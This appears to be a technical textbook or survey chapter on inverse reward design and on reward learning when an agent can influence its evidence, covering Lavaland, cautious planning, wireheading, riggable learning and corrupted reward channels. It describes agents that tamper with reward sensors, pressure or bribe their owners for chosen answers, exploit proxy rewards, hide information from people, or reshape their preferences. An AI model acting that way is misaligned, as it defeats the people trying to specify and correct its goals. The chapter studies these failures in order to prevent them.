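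The robot can compute this programmed reward for every place it visits, but if it maximizes the function as written, it may drive across lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function as a proxy reward, a single observation about what the designer wants, written with a particular environment in mind. The proxy is good evidence about the trade-offs in that environment but may carry no information about anything the environment did not contain.

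### How likely a designer is to write a given proxy

Let M̃ be the training environment, which includes its transitions but no reward. Let θ̃ be the weights of the proxy and θ the weights of the true reward. The features φ(τ) of a trajectory τ might count how many cells of each terrain it crosses, so its true return is θ · φ(τ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer tends to write proxies that produce good behaviour in training, as judged by the true reward:

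p(θ̃ | θ, M̃) = exp(β × θ · φ̃) / Z(θ)

Here φ̃ is the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories the robot would follow in M̃ if it pursued θ̃. The constant β measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy, as it did for the rater in preference learning. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

p(θ | θ̃, M̃) ∝ p(θ) × exp(β × θ · φ̃) / Z(θ)

The normalising constant Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β × θ · φ̃′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ̃′ is the average feature vector for that proxy. It makes the probabilities of all proxies add up to one. The agent can't drop it, because it depends on θ. Without it, the posterior would favour any θ that gives every trajectory a high return.

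Computing Z(θ) is hard because each term requires solving a planning problem, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a limited number of proxies at random and adds up their terms. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(θ) ≈ [ ∑ exp(θ · φ(τ)) ]^β, summed over all trajectories τ in M̃

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy reward, then treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times.

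### Grass and lava

Suppose the robot can reach the target in the training map by crossing either four cells of dirt or two of grass. A dirt cell is worth −1, a grass cell −3 or −1, and a lava cell −10 or +8. The four combinations of grass and lava values are equally likely at first. The robot considers a positive value for lava possible because it has never encountered this terrain. As Dylan Hadfield-Menell put it in an interview with Filan (2021), for all the robot knows, lava could be a magic carpet.

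To keep the sum in Z(θ) short, suppose the designer has just two proxies to choose from, one for each route, and writes the one that sends the robot along the dirt. With β = 1:

| Grass | Lava | Prior | True return, dirt route | True return, grass route | Likelihood of the proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −10 | 0.25 | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −3 | +8 | 0.25 | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
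| −1 | −10 | 0.25 | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| −1 | +8 | 0.25 | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The probability that grass is worth −3 has risen from 0.5 to 0.88, but the probability that lava is worth −10 is still 0.5. No route in training crosses lava, so the formula multiplies the lava weight by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(θ). The likelihood therefore does not depend on the lava weight, and the weight's posterior equals its prior.

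A correlated prior would change this, as on the icy field. If lava were bad in 80% of the cases where grass is worth −3 and in 20% of the other cases, the same proxy would raise the probability of bad lava from 0.5 to 0.73.

### Why driving across lava doesn't help

Now the robot goes into service somewhere with lava. It learns where the lava is and how its wheels grip there, which is evidence about η. It can also compute its programmed reward on each lava cell. Suppose the proxy gives lava a value of 0. The robot crosses a cell and gets a reading of 0, as its own program already implied. For a history h collected in deployment:

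p(h | θ, θ̃, η) ∝ ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, η) × R(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, θ̃)

The readings depend on the proxy θ̃, which the robot knows, and not on the true reward θ, so even a million readings of 0 would leave the probability that lava is bad at 0.5. An agent that mistook them for readings of the true reward would become certain that lava is harmless.

Filan objects to the example because a robot destroyed by lava has misjudged the dynamics, not only the reward. He suggests a cleaner version, in which the robot crosses the lava unharmed and people later burn their hands on the robot. The robot could then have a perfect map and a perfect model of its own movement and still not know that it had done anything wrong.

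Beliefs about η can affect beliefs about θ in one indirect way. If the robot is unsure how the training environment M̃ worked, later discoveries may change how it interprets the proxy, just as finding the path open changed the interpretation of the neighbour's walk. The examples here assume that the robot knows M̃ exactly.

### Planning with a belief that will not improve

Suppose the robot must now choose between a dirt route of four cells and a lava route of two. Three ways of planning give these values:

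| Planning rule | Lava route | Dirt route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the proxy literally | 0 | −4 | Lava |
| Use the posterior mean | −2 | −4 | Lava |
| Use the worst case | −20 | −4 | Dirt |

Maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the posterior mean. Lava's mean value is −1, no worse than dirt, so the robot takes the short cut through the lava even though it is completely unsure of lava's value. This is Bayes-optimal if the prior is right, but the robot would have kept to the dirt if the probability of lava being bad had been above 0.56.

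Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst case instead. The robot draws a set of weights θᵢ from its posterior and looks for the trajectory whose lowest return under any of them is highest:

τ* = argmax over τ of [ minᵢ θᵢ · φ(τ) ]

Hadfield-Menell defended this to Filan partly as a stand-in for a better prior, because real-world surprises are more often catastrophic than wonderful and a symmetric prior doesn't reflect that. One could give the prior a long tail of very bad values, but caution has a similar effect and doesn't require specifying the tail. Caution also has a drawback, as it did in the half-monitored room. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold too.

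The worst case also depends on something that expected reward ignores, the zero point of the reward. Like preference labels, the proxy cannot reveal a constant added to every return. Suppose the robot has to step onto either dirt or lava. Under one sample lava is 9 worse than dirt, and under the other it is 9 better. The robot can express these differences by fixing the value of either terrain at zero:

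| Zero point | Worst value of lava | Worst value of dirt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt is always 0 | −9 | 0 | Dirt |
| Lava is always 0 | 0 | −9 | Lava |

Both rows describe the same beliefs, but a robot that is meant to be cautious goes onto the lava when it plans with the second. If nobody fixes the zero point, the sampling procedure gives each θᵢ an arbitrary constant, and the sample with the lowest constant alone determines the plan. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the first attempt at cautious planning "totally failed" for this reason, and that it took a long time to work out why.

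The designer therefore has to choose a reference, which determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. If the starting state is worth zero under every sample, the robot tends to stay put. If every sample instead gives the same value to the average features seen in training, the robot looks for a route that resembles its training behaviour. A third option compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same θᵢ. The training reference worked best in a preliminary test, probably because the new maps still contained routes much like the old ones.

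That test also compared taking one worst case for the whole trajectory with taking a separate one at each step, and the separate version was much more reliable. If a map had three unfamiliar terrains and each was bad in half of the samples, independently, only one sample in eight would be bad for all three. Taking the worst case separately at each step allows a different sample to supply the bad value for each terrain.

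### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They compared their method, under each of the two approximations of Z(θ), with a robot that maximized the proxy reward as written.

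In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. A second version modelled reward hacking, where an agent earns a high programmed reward in a way the designer did not intend. Two sensors each labelled the terrain and agreed throughout training, so the proxy was evidence only about the sum of their weights. If the weights for "target" add up to 10, they could be 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. On the test maps, one sensor labelled lava as a target and the other labelled it as grass. A robot that takes the proxy literally may head for that lava, while a cautious one prefers a target on which both sensors agree.

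In both versions, the robot that used inverse reward design with cautious planning entered lava less often than the robot that took the written reward literally. This was expected because the features made it obvious which terrain was new.

The harder versions had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, aiming for values of 1, 0.1 and −0.2. The results were about as good as with terrain labels, because many weightings of the 50 numbers fit the three known terrains equally well but give lava different rewards. In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as one of the three known terrains. Every method did much worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target before the reward inference began.

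The tests show that the posterior can identify what is unfamiliar, even in 50 dimensions. But as on the Bottleneck grid, all the surprises are bad, so the results don't measure how much reward an agent would lose by being too cautious.

### Asking the designer to compare reward functions

Since deployment adds no evidence about what the designer wants, any further evidence has to come from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to choose repeatedly from small sets of reward functions. In their example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. Her proxy correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys an overnight flight. The original proxy shows only which flight she likes best. A well-chosen question asks her to compare two reward functions that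 pick worse flights, one choosing a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, so the assistant can infer that she dislikes flying overnight.

The small sets also make Z(θ) easy to compute, because it becomes a sum over a handful of proxies. The agent chooses each set to maximise the information it expects from the answer.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers, who answered 20 questions in each run. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was to navigate a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. A choice from the full set of proxies gave more information at first, but smaller sets led to lower regret in new environments after as few as five questions. Choosing the sets for their information content worked much better than choosing them at random.

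However, the method cannot reveal how the designer values lava when the map contains none. Two reward functions that differ only in their lava weight produce the same behaviour on such a map, so a designer who looks at the behaviour has no reason to prefer either. Mindermann and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest changing the environment as well as the question.

### One proxy for each environment

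Designers normally adjust a single reward function until it works in every test environment, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and combine them by multiplying their likelihoods:

p(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ᵢ p(θ̃ᵢ | θ, M̃ᵢ)

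In the lava example, suppose the designer now considers a map with the two-cell lava route and the four-cell dirt route, and writes a proxy that keeps the robot on the dirt. The designer would almost certainly write this proxy if lava is worth −10, but would write it with a probability of only about two in a billion if lava is worth +8. This additional proxy therefore settles which value is right, which a million readings in deployment could not do. Even a robot that plans with the posterior mean will now avoid lava.

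Ratner and colleagues tested the approach on people recruited online. Thirty designed rewards for a grid world, and 60 designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person, a vase and a table. Writing a separate proxy reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 70% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it as much easier.

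To test whether the benefit came from treating the proxies as evidence rather than from separating them, Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the single joint proxy. This reduced its regret in the grid world, but separate proxies still did significantly better. Their advantage was largest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five present, writing each proxy was as hard as writing the joint one. Participants saw the route they were supposed to produce, so the study measured how well people can turn a known goal into numbers, which is easier than also having to work out the goal.

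Someone still has to think of including lava in an environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose the next environment, picking the one whose proxy reward it expects to be most informative about θ. In a simulated driving task, this reduced regret faster than picking environments at random or picking those with the most nearby obstacles. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward led to a crash. Fourteen robotics experts also produced rewards that led to fewer driving violations when the robot chose the environments.

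The robot can only propose environments from the set it has, so it will never ask about lava if no map in the set contains it. He and Dragan warn that failures will still come as a surprise if deployment is drastically different from the environments in the set.

### A fixed proxy and a very capable agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, leave out the training environment altogether. In their model, the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward:

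p(θ̃ | θ, η) = p(θ̃ | θ)

The agent learns its environment perfectly and then maximises the proxy reward as written. It does not infer what the designer meant, so it has no posterior over θ that could make it cautious about lava. The reward depends only on the outcome, which for a coding agent would be the entire future record of its work.

Their main theorem gives the least information a proxy must carry for the agent's average true reward to reach a safety threshold V:

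I(θ; θ̃) ≥ (1/p) × KL( V ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

I is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the true reward. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises a reward function chosen without any knowledge of the designer or the environment. KL measures how different two biased coins are when its two arguments are their chances of heads. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these chances. When p is small, the proxy must rank many safe outcomes correctly, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

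With V = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That would fit in a 300-kilobyte file, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe proxy is impractical. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for their coding agent because they assume that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of outcomes.

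The safety threshold is no higher than the average reward of the best policy chosen without any information. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little harm, whereas a very capable one pursuing the wrong goal may change the world drastically. A second theorem shows that a limited agent can still be useful. Even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that behaviour, given finitely many policies and outcomes and a mild condition. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the penalty should be.

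The bound depends on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about another. In Lavaland, however, four weights determine the reward of every trajectory, and 40 bits are enough to give each weight one of 1,024 values. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which groups of similar outcomes share a reward. They argue that the bound stays large if the outcomes in a group also tend to be possible or impossible together. Real preferences surely lie somewhere between four weights and a separate number for every possible future, and the size of the bound depends on where they fall in that range.

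The agent in the model also has a source of evidence that it doesn't use. If θ and η were independent, and rewards were independent and identically distributed across outcomes, every policy fixed in advance would have the same expected reward as the pursuit of an arbitrary goal. The model is meant to make ordinary behaviour safer, which requires rewards and transitions to be correlated. A Bayesian agent could then learn about θ by observing what ordinary behaviour leads to. Marklund and colleagues do mention learning from the environment as a possible remedy, along with feedback and questions to the designer during deployment. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) similarly found that indefinitely optimising a proxy that omits some of what people care about can make them arbitrarily worse off, while updating the proxy over time can lead to better results.

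### When the designer or the prior is wrong

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer is nearly optimal in training. The parameter β sets how close to optimal the designer is assumed to be, and a wrong value distorts the posterior. In the grass example, the probability that grass is worth −3 is 0.88 with β = 1 but above 0.9999 with β = 5. If the designer copied the proxy from another project without checking the robot's behaviour, the right β is close to zero and the probability should have stayed near 0.5.

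Repeated errors mislead the inference more than careless ones do. Suppose the designer tests in a simulator that wrongly shows the robot damaging the lawn, and writes three proxies for three similar maps, each avoiding grass. Multiplying the likelihoods raises the probability of −3 to 0.998, although all three proxies reflect one mistake. The same problem arose with the ill-informed rater in preference learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model treats errors as independent, and leave systematic errors to future work.

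The designer's choice of training environment may also be informative, but the model doesn't account for it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that designers tend to select environments that communicate what they think is important. The absence of lava might then mean that Alice considers it irrelevant, or that she never thought of it. The agent should behave in opposite ways in these two cases, but the likelihood doesn't distinguish them.

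The prior has to include the true reward or something close to it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes linear rewards as a common simplification that keeps inference tractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where this simplification would fail. If the robot's only features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants.

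More evidence does not correct such a prior. Mindermann and colleagues ran their flight and navigation tasks with a true reward that included interactions between features, while the agent assumed a linear reward. After 20 questions, the agent was confident about θ, but its regret in new environments remained high. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves a related result for a robot that takes orders from a person. If the robot's model of the person's preferences omits something they care about, it will keep taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

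## Learning about the reward when the agent can influence the evidence

A robot that learns what its owner wants by asking could also pressure the owner into giving a particular answer. Its belief about the reward might then reflect that pressure instead of what the owner wants. Correct Bayesian updating accounts for the pressure, provided the robot has the right model of how its actions affect the evidence.

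### The expected posterior equals the prior

Let π be any policy and h a history it might produce. Before acting, the agent can average the posterior over all these histories, weighting each by its probability under the agent's own prior:

∑ p(h | π) × p(θ | h) = ∑ p(h | π) × p(θ) × p(h | θ, π) / p(h | π)

= p(θ) × ∑ p(h | θ, π) = p(θ)

The first line applies Bayes' rule, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all histories add up to one. The result is the prior under every policy, so no policy can shift the belief in a particular direction on average.

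Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the owner answers correctly 90% of the time. The answer "left" raises the robot's belief in "left" to 0.9, and the answer "right" lowers it to 0.1. Either answer moves the belief by 0.4, but the robot considers both answers equally likely, so its average belief after asking is still 0.5.

Now suppose the robot can bribe the owner to say "left" wherever the goal is. The answer then has likelihood 1 under both hypotheses, so the correct posterior is 0.5. If the robot treats the bribed answer as honest, its belief that the goal is on the left rises to 0.9 every time. A robot that finds goals on the left easier to reach would then have a reason to offer the bribe. The property fails because the robot uses one distribution to predict the answer and another to interpret it.

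### Value reinforcement learning

An agent that maximises its reward readings has a reason to tamper with them, a problem called wireheading. For example, a chess agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss could alter its sensor to always report 1. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent planning over beliefs will tamper in this way if doing so guarantees the maximum reward from then on.

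Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that treats the reading as evidence about a true utility function. The agent takes one action, reaches state s and receives one reading r. The true reward is u_θ(s), but the sensor may alter it on the way to the agent. The agent has two distributions:

- B(r | s) is its prediction of the reading, including the effects of any tampering.
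- C(θ) is its prior over utility functions, which it updates as if the sensor were honest. A reading of r therefore rules out every θ for which u_θ(s) is not r.

The value of an action is the expected utility under the belief the agent will hold afterwards:

V(a) = ∑ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(θ | s, r) × u_θ(s), summed over s, r and θ

The agent still has a reason to tamper. Every θ with nonzero probability after the update gives the state a value of exactly r, so V(a) equals the expected reading.

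In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, the chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose on purpose. It believes with probability 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and with probability 1/3 that losing is worth 1. If it loses and fixes the sensor at 1, the reading rules out −1, and the agent becomes certain that losing was worth 1. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

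Their remedy is to allow only actions for which the two distributions agree:

B(r | s) = C(r | s), for every reading r and every state s the action might lead to

C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give s the value r. The tampering plan fails this test because B gives a reading of 1 probability 1, while C gives it probability 1/3. For allowed actions, the expected posterior equals the prior, and the value becomes:

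V(a) = ∑ B(s | a) × C(θ) × u_θ(s), summed over s and θ

Losing on purpose is now worth −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position. It can still learn from the reading it receives after acting.

The result rests on three assumptions:

- B and C agree in every state where the sensor is honest.
- At least one action passes the test.
- The sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately tampers with it.

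The test removes the incentive to tamper, but it does not detect all tampering. If the two hypotheses about losing were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass, because both readings would still have probability 0.5. The agent would learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter expect such cases to be rare because tampering usually takes effort, and the agent has nothing to gain from it.

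In a test of the method on a toy problem with 20 states, some of which had a faulty sensor, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. The theory covers a single action and a single reading, and longer sequences are left to future work.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

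Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a wider class of learning processes. For them, a learning process is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history, whether or not the rule is Bayesian. Let η describe the environment, including how people in it would answer questions. They define three terms:

- A process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment alone determines the probability of each reward function, so that p(θ | h) = ∑ p(θ | η) × p(η | h). This is the formula from the icy field.
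- A process is **unriggable** if the expected final reward function, an average weighted by the final probabilities, is the same under every policy from any point onwards.
- A process is **riggable** if some choice of policy changes that average.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever reward function the parent names. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, paying 10 where the doctor's pays 1. How the process is classified depends on what the child believes about the parents:

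| Child's prior about the answers | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. In the bottom row, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the career.

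The middle row is less obvious. In one environment η, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The process assigns probability 1 to whichever answer the child hears, so the probability of "banker" given η would have to be 1 if the child asks the mother and 0 if the child asks the father, which is impossible for a fixed p(θ | η).

An unriggable process can still give the agent a bad incentive. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button so that it is rewarded if its side loses instead. White's victory is the goal with probability 0.5 whether or not the agent presses the button, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will press it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

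A riggable process can even make an agent give up reward under every candidate function. If asking the mother in the bottom row carried a penalty of 1, the child would still ask her, for a return of 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. Yet the penalty makes asking her worse under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce such a sacrifice if its reward functions are suitably relabelled, and that no unriggable process can.

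They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and they prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives the same predictions and the same expected reward function after every complete history. An agent maximising expected return would therefore behave identically under both.

For the middle row, the equivalent process assigns an equal mixture of the two reward functions when the parents disagree. If both say "banker", it assigns 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function, and if both say "doctor", it assigns the same combination with the two functions swapped. After the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the expected reward function is the banker function.

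The theorem also applies to the chess agent, so some uninfluenceable process would lead it to press the button too. An uninfluenceable process can therefore fail to learn what its designer intended.

### Refusing to ask, and asking for no reason

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a 4 × 3 grid. The agent starts with money one square to its north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions.

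They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose reward function is the one that would have resulted from a fixed default policy. Here the default is to walk straight to the mother, so the correct reward function is whatever she would say. The counterfactual agent can use what it already knows about her answer without asking. The table gives the return of each learned policy under that correct function:

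| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Its return | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

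In the top row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to hear it before the banker function applies. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking because the money is worth 5 under the mixture. The results are averages over 1,000 runs of agents trained with Q-learning.

The scores favour the counterfactual agent because the experiment uses that agent's own standard as the correct one. But the experiment does show that an agent can know exactly what its teacher would say and still benefit from not asking.

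### Corrupted reward readings

Value reinforcement learning assumes that the sensor is accurate unless the agent interferes with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function that converts that reward into the sensor's reading. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a house robot's sensor and produce a reading of 1.

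If every form of corruption is possible, the readings cannot identify the true rewards. For any true reward function R, there is a corruption function under which 1 − R would produce exactly the same readings. For example, the sensor gives the same readings if the shower is worth 1 and the sensor is accurate as it does if the shower is worth 0 and the sensor inverts every reward.

Over t steps, any policy's returns under the two hypotheses add up to t, so a policy that does well under one does badly under the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

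For a Bayesian agent, the readings therefore never change the relative probability of a hypothesis and its mirror image. If the prior favours the honest sensor by 99 to 1, the ratio is still 99 to 1 after a million readings.

An agent can still do badly when only a few states are corrupt. Even if it maximises expected true reward and can move freely between states, its average regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n in the worst case, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt (0.9 for ten such states). The agent settles on the state that looks best, and in some environment with the same readings, that state is corrupt. The agent may still do well on average if its prior is good.

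### Evidence that can be cross-checked

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so a corrupt state is the only witness to its own value. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can overcome the problem if it can learn about a state from elsewhere. They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the evidence, and that at most q states are corrupt. The agent can then learn every true reward if each state meets one of two conditions:

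- The agent can learn about it from a state known to be safe.
- The agent can learn about it from more than 2q states.

With q = 2, five reports are enough, because at least three are correct and the agent can take a majority vote. The conditions separate the possible sources of evidence:

| Source | Can it restore learning? |
|---|---|
| The agent's own reward readings | No, unless nothing is corrupt |
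| Actions of a person it is assisting | Sometimes, but they mostly reveal the value of nearby states |
| Stories about what people value | Yes, if it can hear about any state from many places |
| A person's careful evaluations | Yes, if it can receive them somewhere safe, such as a laboratory |

The result applies better to faulty senses than to faulty people. If every storyteller shares the same prejudice, hearing the story in more places doesn't help. Similarly, three proxies written with the same faulty simulator all repeated the same mistake.

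Without cross-checks, the agent can reduce the risk by choosing at random among states with high readings, a method called quantilisation. In a test with four good squares and one corrupt square, ordinary Q-learning earned an average true reward of 0.009 per step because it stayed on the corrupt square. A quantilising agent earned 0.765, but that fell to 0.049 when there was only one good square.

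An agent can have the right evidence and still misuse it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a game in which the reported payouts of two options suddenly swapped or stayed the same. Either pattern could come from an honest scorekeeper or from one who had started reporting the opposite of every result. The models also saw a verified record of one round, which was enough to determine whether the scorekeeper was honest.

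A model with 72 billion parameters identified every lying scorekeeper. But when nothing had changed, it also labeled an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time. Its accuracy in these unchanged cases was about 35 percentage points lower when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5, although either record was conclusive. The models were older and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so current models may do better.

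### Specifying how the evidence arises

The main objection to these remedies is that they need a correct model of how the evidence arises, which the agent may be unable to learn. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make this point about direct Bayesian learning from a user's feedback in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent never observes the true reward, so it has no data on how feedback depends on that reward, and the designer has to specify the likelihood. The usual model assumes that the user is roughly rational, so it does not describe a user the agent has manipulated.

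They reply that the counterfactual approach partly avoids the problem. The agent can learn from experience how its user produces feedback, then predict what the user would have said under a safe default policy. This works only if the same causal mechanisms operate in both cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy.

Everitt and Hutter had encountered the same difficulty in 2016. If a designer could specify how every state of the sensor alters the reward, the agent could maximise the unaltered reward and would not need their test. They considered such a specification too hard to write in most settings. Instead, they suggested deriving C from the agent's predictions in a few states where the sensor is known not to alter the reward. Two such states were enough in their toy problem, which had ten possible utility functions, but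 Everitt and Hutter left open what happens when none of the possible functions fits.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to define an uninfluenceable one in advance, including what counts as "asking" and "parent". Even an uninfluenceable process may have the wrong target. A commenter on *learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing their paper, imagines an agent whose reward is how much its teacher smiles. The agent has a strong reason to drug the teacher, even though it cannot influence which reward function it has.

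An assistant with a correct model may still have reasons to interfere with evidence. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant with the same goals as a person may hide information to learn the person's preferences from what they choose without it. This reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences directly. The assistant may also hide information if the person makes more mistakes when given all of it.

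All of this assumes that θ is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduces a model in which the agent's actions can change the person's reward function. An agent could then correctly predict that the person will come to want something easier to provide. The expected-posterior property still holds for what the person wanted at the start, but it does not prevent the agent from changing what the person wants later.
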